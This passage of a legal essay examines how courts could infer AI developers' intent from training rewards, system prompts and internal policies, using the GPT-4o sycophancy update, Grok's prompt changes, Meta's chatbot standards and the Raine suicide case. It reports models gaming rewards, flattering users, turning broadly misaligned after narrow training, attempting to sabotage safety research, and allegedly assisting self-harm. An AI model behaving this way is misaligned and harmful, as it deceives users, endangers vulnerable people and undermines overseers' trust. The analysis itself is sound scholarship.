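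Bant's presumption of knowledge would do little to prove that the company knew about the fasting advice. It covers the features that a system needs to work as designed. Trivago's income depended on fees from booking sites, and Captain Cook College made more money because unsuitable students stayed enrolled. The homework chatbot would work as designed without giving the fasting advice. A claimant would need other evidence of knowledge, such as the pre-launch test results.

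| | Trivago | Captain Cook College | Homework chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | Advertisements, page design, fees and ranking | Enrolment through recruiters, without the earlier checks | Training, testing, launch and handling of complaints |
| Harmful result | Dearer rooms presented as good deals | Debts for people unsuited to the courses | Dangerous diet advice |
| Does the company profit from the result? | Yes, through fees | Yes, through tuition payments | No, except by saving the cost of a fix |
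| Best evidence of awareness | The fee was a major factor in the ranking | It had built checks against this risk | The test results, if decision-makers saw them |

Sometimes the model is better understood as a product. If the developer licenses it to a company that makes school software, the chatbot runs inside that company's system. The developer's system is then the one that made the model, which includes choosing the data, testing the model and deciding to release it. The fasting advice may show that something went wrong in that system, much as investigators traced a burst fuel tank back to Ford's design meetings. Even when the developer runs the chatbot itself, the system that made the model is usually more useful to examine, because people made choices in it.

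A model can also depart from what its makers wanted. For example, the homework chatbot might give diet advice despite clear instructions never to do so. On Bant's theory, the company can argue that the system failed to operate according to its terms, as when the cook's food processor breaks. This defence is reasonable for a rare fault that engineers correct quickly, but much weaker if the company sees the same fault every month and changes nothing.

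A company is not always excused when people working for it break its rules. The Australian Institute of Professional Education, another course provider, used 35 contractors to find students. It paid them for enrolments that lasted until the cut-off date, dropped contractors who missed monthly targets and did not train them in consumer law. Many complaints reached the chief executive, but the company made no significant changes. The judge accepted that the contractors' conduct was relevant to the company's system even where it was not legally the company's own, because the contracts and commissions encouraged it. Similarly, a developer that rewards a model for behaviour that regularly leads it to break the developer's rules cannot treat those breaches as outside its system.

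The result for the homework chatbot depends on details that would not appear in any transcript. Suppose support staff answer every complaint about diet advice with an apology and close the case, because the company has no procedure for sending such complaints to engineers. Bant would treat the missing procedure as part of the system. If the company had abolished an earlier procedure because it kept delaying launches, that would be strong evidence that the company intended to put speed first and was reckless about the danger. If nobody had thought of creating a procedure, the evidence would point more towards negligence.

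### Objections

Culture is a vague basis for a criminal charge. A developer may have a careful safety team, an impatient sales department and a research group that ignores both, and a prosecutor could call any of these its culture. Bant and Faugno reply that courts can look at practices in the part of the business responsible for the harm. They compare two reviews of Crown, an Australian casino company. The accounting firm Deloitte surveyed staff and interviewed managers about the culture as a whole. An independent expert looked at policies and practices in the parts of the casino where the misconduct had happened, a method that gives a court firmer evidence to examine.

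Reading intent from a company's systems still requires choosing how broadly to describe them. The homework chatbot's developer looks careful if its system is described as "testing every model before release", but much worse if it is described as "reducing test results to one page before anyone senior sees them". Both descriptions are accurate. Bant would choose the level of detail relevant to the legal question, which is sensible but still leaves a lot of room for legal disagreement.

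Reading intent from corporate culture also risks treating carelessness as recklessness. Australia has a separate rule for corporate negligence in section 12.4. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* explains that a company can be negligent when its employees' conduct is viewed as a whole, even if no individual was negligent. If merely failing to build a good culture also proved recklessness, the rules for negligence and recklessness would overlap almost completely. The fourth method of proof in section 12.3 comes closest to this, and repealing it would reduce the risk.

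Bant replies that leaving something out can be a deliberate choice. This is convincing for Captain Cook College, which removed checks it knew were working, but less so for a safeguard that nobody at the company had ever considered. An outsider can describe almost any oversight as a choice once the harm has happened. A court that wants to keep recklessness separate from intent should require evidence that the company had noticed the danger, such as an abandoned safeguard, a test result or repeated complaints.

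Companies might respond to the doctrine by discouraging honest discussion. If a court may later treat a tester's message that "this is going to hurt a child" as proof of a reckless culture, managers have a reason to keep such warnings out of writing. But what the company did next matters more than the message. A long argument followed by a fix, or by a reasoned decision to accept a small risk, suggests that the company took the danger seriously. Silence is also less useful to a company under a systems approach than under the identification doctrine, because a court can still examine the incentives, the complaints and the missing safeguards. The concern is still fair for a company that debates openly and then makes the wrong decision, because its records will be much easier to quote than those of a company that never discussed the problem.

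Finally, a defect may persist because the company is incompetent. The ferry company's failings ran through the whole organisation, but nobody would infer that it wanted the ship to sink. With language models, a defect may also persist because competent engineers tried to remove it and failed, as happened with ChatGPT's false statements in *Walters*.

Bant allows a company to prove that it made a mistake, and a prompt attempt to correct the fault would support that claim. For AI, a serious attempt should count even if it fails. If a developer spent six months retraining its model, that is good evidence that it did not want the harmful answers. But the retraining is also evidence that the developer knew about them, so if it leaves the chatbot online, it still needs a good reason for continuing to take the risk.

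## Reading the training objective

A developer that trains or retrains a model has to decide which answers to reward, and usually writes that decision down. The written record is the closest thing in the company's files to a statement of intent, and Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts read it as one. But the model may learn something other than what the developer hoped the reward would produce.

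### From the aim to the behaviour

A developer who wants a helpful chatbot can't measure helpfulness directly, so it picks a proxy, which is something it can measure, such as how often users press the thumbs-up button. Training then adjusts the model until its answers score well on the proxy. The way the model learns to score well may or may not involve being helpful.

A training objective can be a poor proxy for what its developers want. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course. Someone who read only the training objective would have concluded that OpenAI wanted points. The boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and went round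 in circles there, crashing and catching fire, and scored on average 20% more than human players.

A model can also learn a goal that differs from the proxy its developers chose to express their intent. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end. The reward specified exactly what they wanted, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

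Inferring an aim from a proxy is also difficult because several aims can fit the same proxy. A company might reward thumbs-up ratings because it wants to help people, because it wants them to renew their subscriptions, or because the data was free. The inference is safest when the reward measures the behaviour in dispute. A reward for long conversations is good evidence that somebody wanted long conversations, but much weaker evidence that anybody wanted the chatbot to talk a teenager out of going to bed, even though that would prolong the conversation.

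### Four routes to the same harm

If a chatbot congratulates a man on stopping his heart medication, its developer could have produced this answer in very different ways.

| Case | What the developer did | Likely mental state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harm was the aim | It sells a herbal remedy and rewards answers that turn people against their prescriptions | Purpose |
| Known side effect | It rewards agreement to keep subscribers. Its tests show that the model nearly always applauds people who stop their medication, and managers accept this | Knowledge, or recklessness if the result was only likely |
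| Foreseeable result of a bad proxy | It rewards thumbs-up ratings, and nobody considers that people like answers that agree with them | Negligence |
| Surprise | It trains the model on an unrelated task, and the medical advice gets worse for reasons nobody had suspected | None |

The reward could be identical in the known side effect and bad proxy cases. They differ in whether anyone foresaw the result, and a court needs the test results and the messages about them to determine that.

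### Foreseeing a result and intending it

English law sometimes treats a known side effect as intended. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit something hard and died of a fractured skull. Prosecutors did not claim that Woollin wanted to kill or seriously injure him. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter, because realising there is a substantial risk amounts to recklessness, and murder requires intention. A jury may find intention without desire only if death or serious injury was a "virtual certainty" and the defendant realised this. The Court of Appeal added in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003) that even then the jury does not have to find intention.

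The philosopher Michael Bratman thought that someone could be certain an act would have an effect without intending that effect. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he compared two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber attacks a school because he expects the children's deaths to frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions factory next door, knowing that the explosion will kill the same children. Only Terror Bomber's plan depends on the deaths. If he learned that the school would be empty that day, he would choose another day, and he would not agree to a troop movement that might lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Strategic Bomber would still bomb the factory if the school were empty, and he might be relieved.

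Bratman's distinction between intending and foreseeing an outcome is useful for analysing companies because their planning leaves documents. A developer that intends its users to become dependent will probably measure dependence, treat a drop as a problem and turn down changes that would reduce it. One that merely foresees dependence has no reason to do any of this. The difference often matters less in law than it did to Bratman, because a rule that requires only knowledge would cover both developers, but it does matter when a rule requires purpose.

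The *Woollin* test is awkward to apply to a service with millions of users. A car manufacturer can be virtually certain that some customers will die in its cars, but nobody thinks it intends their deaths. Woollin, by contrast, threw one particular child. The closest equivalent for a developer would be test results showing that the model gives the dangerous answer nearly every time someone asks a certain question, rather than a calculation that some user will eventually get one.

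### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, covers the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

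OpenAI refines its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

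OpenAI did not give the weights of its signals, but invented numbers show how this can happen. A user shares a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a gushing one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

gushing: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

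The gushing answer scores higher once *w* is above one third, so an engineer who raises *w* from 0.3 to 0.4 reverses which answer the training favours. She may have been thinking only that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is why OpenAI said it found the signal useful.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare the results with the old one, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

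OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease because the signals from users were positive, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, for instance by fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

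There is very little evidence of purpose in this episode. OpenAI's behaviour specification discouraged sycophancy. Bratman's test also favours the company, because users had liked the flattering version in the A/B tests, and a company that wanted flattery would have had a reason to defend it. Nothing in the two accounts suggests that anyone was practically certain of the result beforehand.

A claimant could argue that OpenAI was reckless. Staff knew that GPT-4o might become sycophantic, testers had noticed something wrong with this particular version, and the company considered their doubts and went ahead. The risk also seems hard to justify, since OpenAI expected this personality update to be fairly subtle and could presumably have delayed it. But sensing that the tone is off is very different from warning that the model will encourage someone to do something dangerous. OpenAI also wrote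 that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus at the time. A claimant would need to show that someone had connected the general worry about sycophancy with this update and with a serious danger to users.

Negligence fits best, because the result was foreseeable from the proxy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had reported that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A careful developer would have tested for flattery before rewarding users' approval. A negligence claim would still need someone whom the update harmed during the few days it was live.

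This all relies on OpenAI's own description, which it wrote after a public embarrassment. "Slightly off" may be a fair summary of what the testers reported or an understatement. Their original comments and the notes from the launch discussion would be better evidence. The second account also matters in later cases because it shows that OpenAI has known since 2 May 2025 at the latest that rewarding user ratings can make a model flatter people.

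### Claims that OpenAI trained ChatGPT for engagement

The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts on 14 October 2026. But *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they argue that the harms were foreseeable, and Idaho accuses the company of "reckless behavior".

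Texas filed its own suit nine days later. It alleges that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions to earn users' trust and "further engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). In June, Florida had made the most direct claim about OpenAI's state of mind. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" and alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act like a friend so that people would use it more, which it describes as reckless "at very best" and wilful at worst.

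The states have yet to prove any of this. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect" (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). That reply addresses the claim about safety better than the claim about engagement. OpenAI had addressed engagement a year earlier in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), writing that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It said it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

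Returning is also a form of engagement, so both sides could quote that post. People come back to both good dictionaries and slot machines, and we can't tell the two apart by return rate alone.

Engagement can influence a model without being part of its training objective. If a developer trains ten versions for accuracy and releases the one that people use most, engagement has helped select the model's personality even though no reward signal measured it. OpenAI's May 2025 account lists "usage patterns" among the things the company looks at in A/B tests. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in those tests had been more likely to return daily to the flattering version of GPT-4o. A claim that OpenAI rewarded engagement in training could therefore fail even if OpenAI did choose models for engagement. Florida also points to the memory feature, which it says drew users "further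 and further into engagement". That feature was a product decision and might not appear in the training records.

The records that would settle these questions are mostly internal.

| Record | Would help the states | Would help OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward signals and their weights | Session length or return visits are among them | They include no usage figures, and flattery lowers the score |
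| Launch decisions | Managers preferred a version with more return visits to one that flattered less | Managers chose the less flattering version although people used it less |
| Targets for product and training teams | Bonuses depended on time spent | Bonuses depended on accuracy or finished tasks |
| Research on emotional reliance | Executives read that some users were becoming dependent and changed nothing | The findings led to retraining or new limits |

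Some of these documents may already be on their way to investigators. In June 2026 New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demands records on how the company keeps users engaged and details about sycophancy, Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. It also covers internal policies for the models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

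The most revealing document would probably be a record of what happened when the two goals conflicted. A slide about growth is weak evidence of intent, because nearly every business wants its customers to come back. An instruction to bring back the flattery after an experiment in which a less flattering model lost 2% of its daily users would be much stronger evidence. It would show an intention to flatter, but not necessarily that anyone intended or foresaw that users would become dependent. That would depend on what they knew about how flattery affects users.

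The April 2025 episode is mixed evidence for the states. It shows that user approval had become part of the reward, that OpenAI gave favourable user tests more weight than its testers' doubts, and that the result was flattery. But OpenAI quickly removed the update, which would be odd if it had intended extreme flattery. The states could reply that the company withdrew only the version that had become embarrassing and kept a milder agreeableness that was good for business. To test that, they would need to know how much flattery OpenAI measured in its later models and what level it decided to accept.

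Much of this may affect penalties more than liability. The eight states are suing mainly under consumer protection laws, so the cases could depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product, regardless of what it was trying to achieve in training. Florida's statute allows civil penalties only for wilful violations, but a violation is wilful if the company knew or *should have known* that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A foreseeable result of a bad proxy might meet that definition.

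### When narrow training has broad effects

Some results of training have been surprising. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Nothing in the examples was about ethics, politics or health. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The retrained model argued that AI should enslave humans, and when a user mentioned being bored, it sometimes suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills.

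In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy did not become broadly misaligned. What the model learned apparently depended on whether the code looked like a betrayal of the user or a reasonable response to a request. An investigator could not have told the two datasets apart by counting their security holes.

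Nobody at a company that did this by accident in 2024 could easily have foreseen the result. Before publication, the researchers asked others in the field to rate how surprising various possible findings would be, with the real ones mixed in. The respondents rated the real ones highly surprising. This is unusually good evidence about foresight, because people normally judge what was foreseeable after they know the outcome, which makes it seem more obvious.

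It would be much harder to call the same experience a surprise in late 2026. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026, and by then the leading developers had studied the effect themselves. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that retraining on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it. In November, Anthropic researchers found a similar effect in a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. They had first given it information about how to cheat but had not trained it on harmful answers. The model learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded, and it went on to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour.

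These papers give a careful developer reason to test a model on unrelated questions after training it on narrow, flawed data, and the test is cheap. Choi's negligence standard would not require developers to have adopted the latest research, so a small firm training a model in March 2025 has a reasonable excuse that a large one in late 2026 does not. The excuse is also stronger if the training data was ordinary and none of the studies had found that kind of harm.

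Publication makes evidence of awareness easier to find, though it does not by itself make anyone reckless. Investigators can check whether the people who approved the training cited such a paper in their plans or worked with its authors. If an engineer wrote "check for emergent misalignment" in a training plan in May and a manager crossed it out to save two days, the company can no longer say the result surprised it.

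## Reading system prompts and internal policies

Inferring intent from a system prompt or internal policy takes less guesswork than inferring it from a reward signal, because someone has written down in ordinary language what the model should or may do. These instructions are therefore the closest thing in an AI company's files to an explicit statement of purpose.

Their exact wording matters. Suppose investigators obtain the system prompt of the airline chatbot that gave customers a false refund deadline. It might contain any one of these lines:

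- "Tell customers that the refund deadline has passed." This is a command, and whoever wrote it wanted customers to believe something false.
- "Discourage refund claims where you can." This is encouragement. The writer wanted fewer claims, but may not have wanted the chatbot to lie.
- "You need not correct customers who have the deadline wrong." This is permission. The writer had thought about mistaken customers and did not mind leaving them mistaken.
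- "Never give a false deadline." This is an attempt to prevent the harm, but it also shows that the writer knew the harm might happen.

Before drawing conclusions about the airline, a court would need to know who wrote the line, who approved it, whether it was in force when the customer asked, and whether it changed the chatbot's answers. Engineers can often test the effect by replaying the same conversation many times with and without the line. If the false deadline appears in 60 of 200 answers with the line and 58 of 200 without it, the line made little difference, however bad it looks. The test requires the version of the model that the customer used, which the airline or its supplier may have deleted.

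A system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour within minutes, while a behaviour specification works more slowly, mainly through the people and programs that write and grade training examples. Some parts of the specification may never affect the model.

### Grok's instructions

At about 3.15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that answers users on the social network X. Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said the change was "unauthorized" and had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". An employee had made the change without the usual code review, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*.

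This is good evidence that somebody wanted Grok to talk about the subject. The instruction was a command, and Grok's answers changed soon after it took effect. But xAI did not name the employee, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that the company did not say what had happened to those involved. If a junior employee acted alone, the prompt is evidence of that employee's purpose but only weak evidence of xAI's. If a senior person ordered the change, the word "unauthorized" would be hard to defend. The access logs and the employee's messages would help to establish who was responsible.

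Grok's replies to users included the claim that its instructions required it to accept the story as real. This is slightly better evidence than the chatbot output in Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google, because a model processes its system prompt along with the user's question and can sometimes copy it out. But a model can also output a made-up system prompt, so a court should ask for the actual system prompt file.

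xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) noted. Under Elise Bant's theory of systems intentionality, the repetition may matter more than either change. By February, xAI had reason to know that one employee could rewrite the prompt without approval, and in May it was still possible. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review.

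The July episode is harder to interpret. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July. It added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were "well substantiated". On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

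In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed the posts on an update to code "upstream" of Grok, rather than on the new instruction, which seems the obvious cause. The update was active for 16 hours from about 11 p.m. on 7 July. It made Grok more likely to echo posts by X users, including extremist ones, and gave it other instructions, such as not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". xAI described this as unintended and said it had removed the outdated code.

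If xAI is right, anyone who read only the published prompt would have blamed the wrong sentence. The timing fits xAI's account, because the published line had been in place since the weekend and the notorious posts did not come until Tuesday. But both sets of instructions were active when Grok made those posts, so timing alone cannot show which mattered. Replaying the conversations with each set removed in turn would be much better evidence.

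Musk's comments add two more possible causes. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. On 12 July, the day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted by Maginative). The apology, however, described the cause as independent of the underlying model. Both explanations could be partly true, since an instruction can bring out something a model learned from bad training data. The difference still matters to an investigator, because different people may have chosen the data and written the prompt.

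Even if the published line did contribute, it is poor evidence that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, because it required evidence for the provocative claims it encouraged. Recklessness is more plausible, because The Decoder reported that Grok had already questioned the Holocaust death toll in May. A claimant could argue that people who knew this should not have loosened Grok's instructions without careful testing, but would have to show that whoever approved the July wording knew about the May incident. If the outdated instructions came back by accident, nobody decided to use them that week, which points to negligence in xAI's review of the update.

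### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot answers were acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI products. Global News carried the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which quotes a rule allowing chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one approved example, a chatbot praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

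The document was more than 200 pages long and recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that it was genuine. A spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that those policies prohibited content that sexualises children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently, and Meta declined to share the revised document.

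It is hard to believe that the drafters wrote these passages by accident. They wrote sample sentences and chose an age below which a stricter rule applied, so at least one person had thought about how chatbots should talk to children. They also knew how to write a refusal, since they suggested answering requests for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

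Still, a person can approve a 200-page document without reading every example. The lawyers may have checked the sections on medical advice and defamation and left the rest to others. A claimant would want the drafting history, including margin comments and the names attached to them. If a reviewer wrote "are we sure about this one?" next to the example about the eight-year-old and a manager marked the comment as resolved, the manager could not easily claim to have missed the example. In California, the claimant would also have to show that someone at fault was senior enough to be a managing agent.

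The document is evidence that Meta permitted its chatbots to flirt with children, but it does not prove that Meta wanted them to, since it noted that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Permission can be enough for recklessness. An employee who considers whether a chatbot may have a romantic conversation with a child, and decides that it may, has probably noticed the danger and would struggle to justify accepting it. Section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code, which covers companies that "authorised or permitted" an offence, fits this kind of document well, although prosecutors would first have to identify an offence that the conversations amounted to.

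Senator Ed Markey noted in a letter to Meta that the standards repeatedly used children in hypothetical examples, though Meta purportedly bars them from its platforms. Those examples would make it harder for Meta to argue that it never expected its chatbots to talk to children.

The standards' effect on the chatbots is less clear. Other news organisations had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but a language model can learn to flirt from romance novels without any policy that allows it. If contractors had marked such answers as acceptable during training, the records would link the standards to the flirting. If they had marked them as unacceptable despite the standards, the standards would be embarrassing for Meta but would not explain the flirting.

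### Three versions of OpenAI's rules on suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods, urged him not to let his family find out, and offered to help him write a suicide note.

In October the family added allegations about OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec. Their lawyers said this changed the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct, which could lead to higher damages (Ostrovsky, 2025). Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* quotes an earlier set of guidelines and two versions of the Model Spec.

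| Date | What OpenAI wrote | What the family alleges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", with an answer such as "I can't answer that" | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| 8 May 2024 | Give users "a space" to "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources. ChatGPT "should not change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI removed the refusal rule to keep people talking, five days before it launched GPT-4o |
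| 12 February 2025 | "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" and gently encourage users to seek support. ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and should "never change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and weakened the protection again |

The 2022 text is narrower than the family's reading of it, because a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless has not asked for content that promotes or depicts self-harm. The phrase "you should still take on a task, but the Assistant should provide a refusal", from the same passage, sounds like guidance for people writing or grading sample answers, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT behaved.

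The family claims that OpenAI eliminated the refusal rule in the 2024 text, but elsewhere in their complaint they say the same document required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources. There, they object that this requirement conflicted with an instruction to "assume best intentions", and they blame a rushed launch. Contradictory rules written in a hurry would be better evidence of negligence, or perhaps recklessness, than of a deliberate plan to remove protection.

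The instruction not to quit the conversation could have been meant to keep users on ChatGPT, as the family alleges. It could also have been meant to treat people in crisis better, because a flat "I can't answer that" might leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. The clinicians whose open letter the family cites wanted ChatGPT to tell users that it was not human and could not give them the support they needed. They wanted it to direct users to someone they trusted or a crisis line, rather than refuse flatly or hold a long conversation.

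The wording alone doesn't show which purpose OpenAI had. If a suicide-prevention specialist proposed the sentence after reviewing how people reacted to refusals, it looks like an attempted remedy. If it came from a team with a target for longer conversations, the family's account is much more convincing.

The family alleges that, under the 2025 text, requests for copyrighted material triggered an outright refusal, while suicide came under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations". OpenAI could reply that people in distress, unlike people asking for song lyrics, need an answer. That is a sensible reason not to refuse every conversation about suicide, but it would not explain leaving requests for suicide methods off a list of disallowed content. The remaining ban on enabling self-harm should have covered those requests.

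The family also describes these documents as programming, which leaves another gap in their argument. When OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, it wrote that it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts of it were based on earlier material used in training. The family would need training records to show that either version of the Model Spec changed the model Adam used.

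They do have some evidence about timing. They allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. This fits their claim that the February changes made ChatGPT more dangerous, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway. Comparing ChatGPT's answers to similar messages across all its users before and after 12 February would be more informative.

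The family also argues that ChatGPT followed the Model Spec when it acknowledged Adam's feelings, reassured him and continued the conversation. But offering to help a suicidal boy write a suicide note is very hard to reconcile with a rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the allegations are accurate, the model followed the instruction to keep talking but broke the more important rule on self-harm. OpenAI's responsibility would then depend partly on whether it knew that the model often broke that rule.

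OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported risk factors dating from several years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). These arguments are mainly about causation, not OpenAI's state of mind, but the referrals are also evidence that the model followed the part of the Model Spec about seeking support. The family argues that the instruction to continue the conversation undercut those referrals.

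The lawsuit is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. The families and OpenAI disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from stricter product liability rules.

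### Comparing the documents

| Text | What it could prove | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok's May change | A command, and so the purpose of whoever wrote it | Whether anyone senior ordered or approved it |
| Grok's published July instruction | Encouragement to be provocative, but not to praise Hitler | Whether this line or the outdated instructions led to the posts |
| Meta's standards | Permission, from people who had considered the situation | Whether senior staff read the passages, and whether they affected training |
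| OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 rules | Encouragement to keep users talking, or an attempt to treat them better | Why OpenAI changed the text, and whether the changes reached the model |

Of these, Meta's standards are probably the most damaging to the company that wrote them. Grok's May instruction was more forceful, but xAI disowned it and its author may have been acting alone. Meta's text only permitted the behaviour, but it had gone through the company's approval process. On Peter French's account of corporate decisions, that process turns an employee's view into the company's.

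OpenAI's texts are the most ambiguous, because they forbade the harm the family alleges. They can still help show recklessness, but only together with evidence about how well the prohibition worked.

### When a rule shows awareness

A company that writes a rule against a harm has usually thought about that harm. The February 2025 Model Spec gave "providing self-harm instructions" as an example of how ChatGPT might cause harm by doing what a user asked. After that, OpenAI could not plausibly claim that it had never considered the possibility.

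It would be unfair to treat a rule only as evidence that the developer was aware of a risk, because a careful company writes more of these rules than a careless one. Suppose two developers release homework chatbots, and only one has a rule against recommending extreme diets. Both chatbots give a girl the same dangerous advice. On that reading, the developer that had tried to prevent the harm would be in a worse position than the one that had never thought about it.

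What a rule shows about intent depends on what the developer did next. If engineers tested the model against the rule, found few failures and corrected them, the rule is evidence of care. If they found that the model broke the rule in a third of long conversations and managers launched the model anyway, the rule helps prove that the managers understood the danger. If nobody tested the model against the rule, the developer may have been negligent, but its managers may honestly have believed the rule was working.

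### Published specifications

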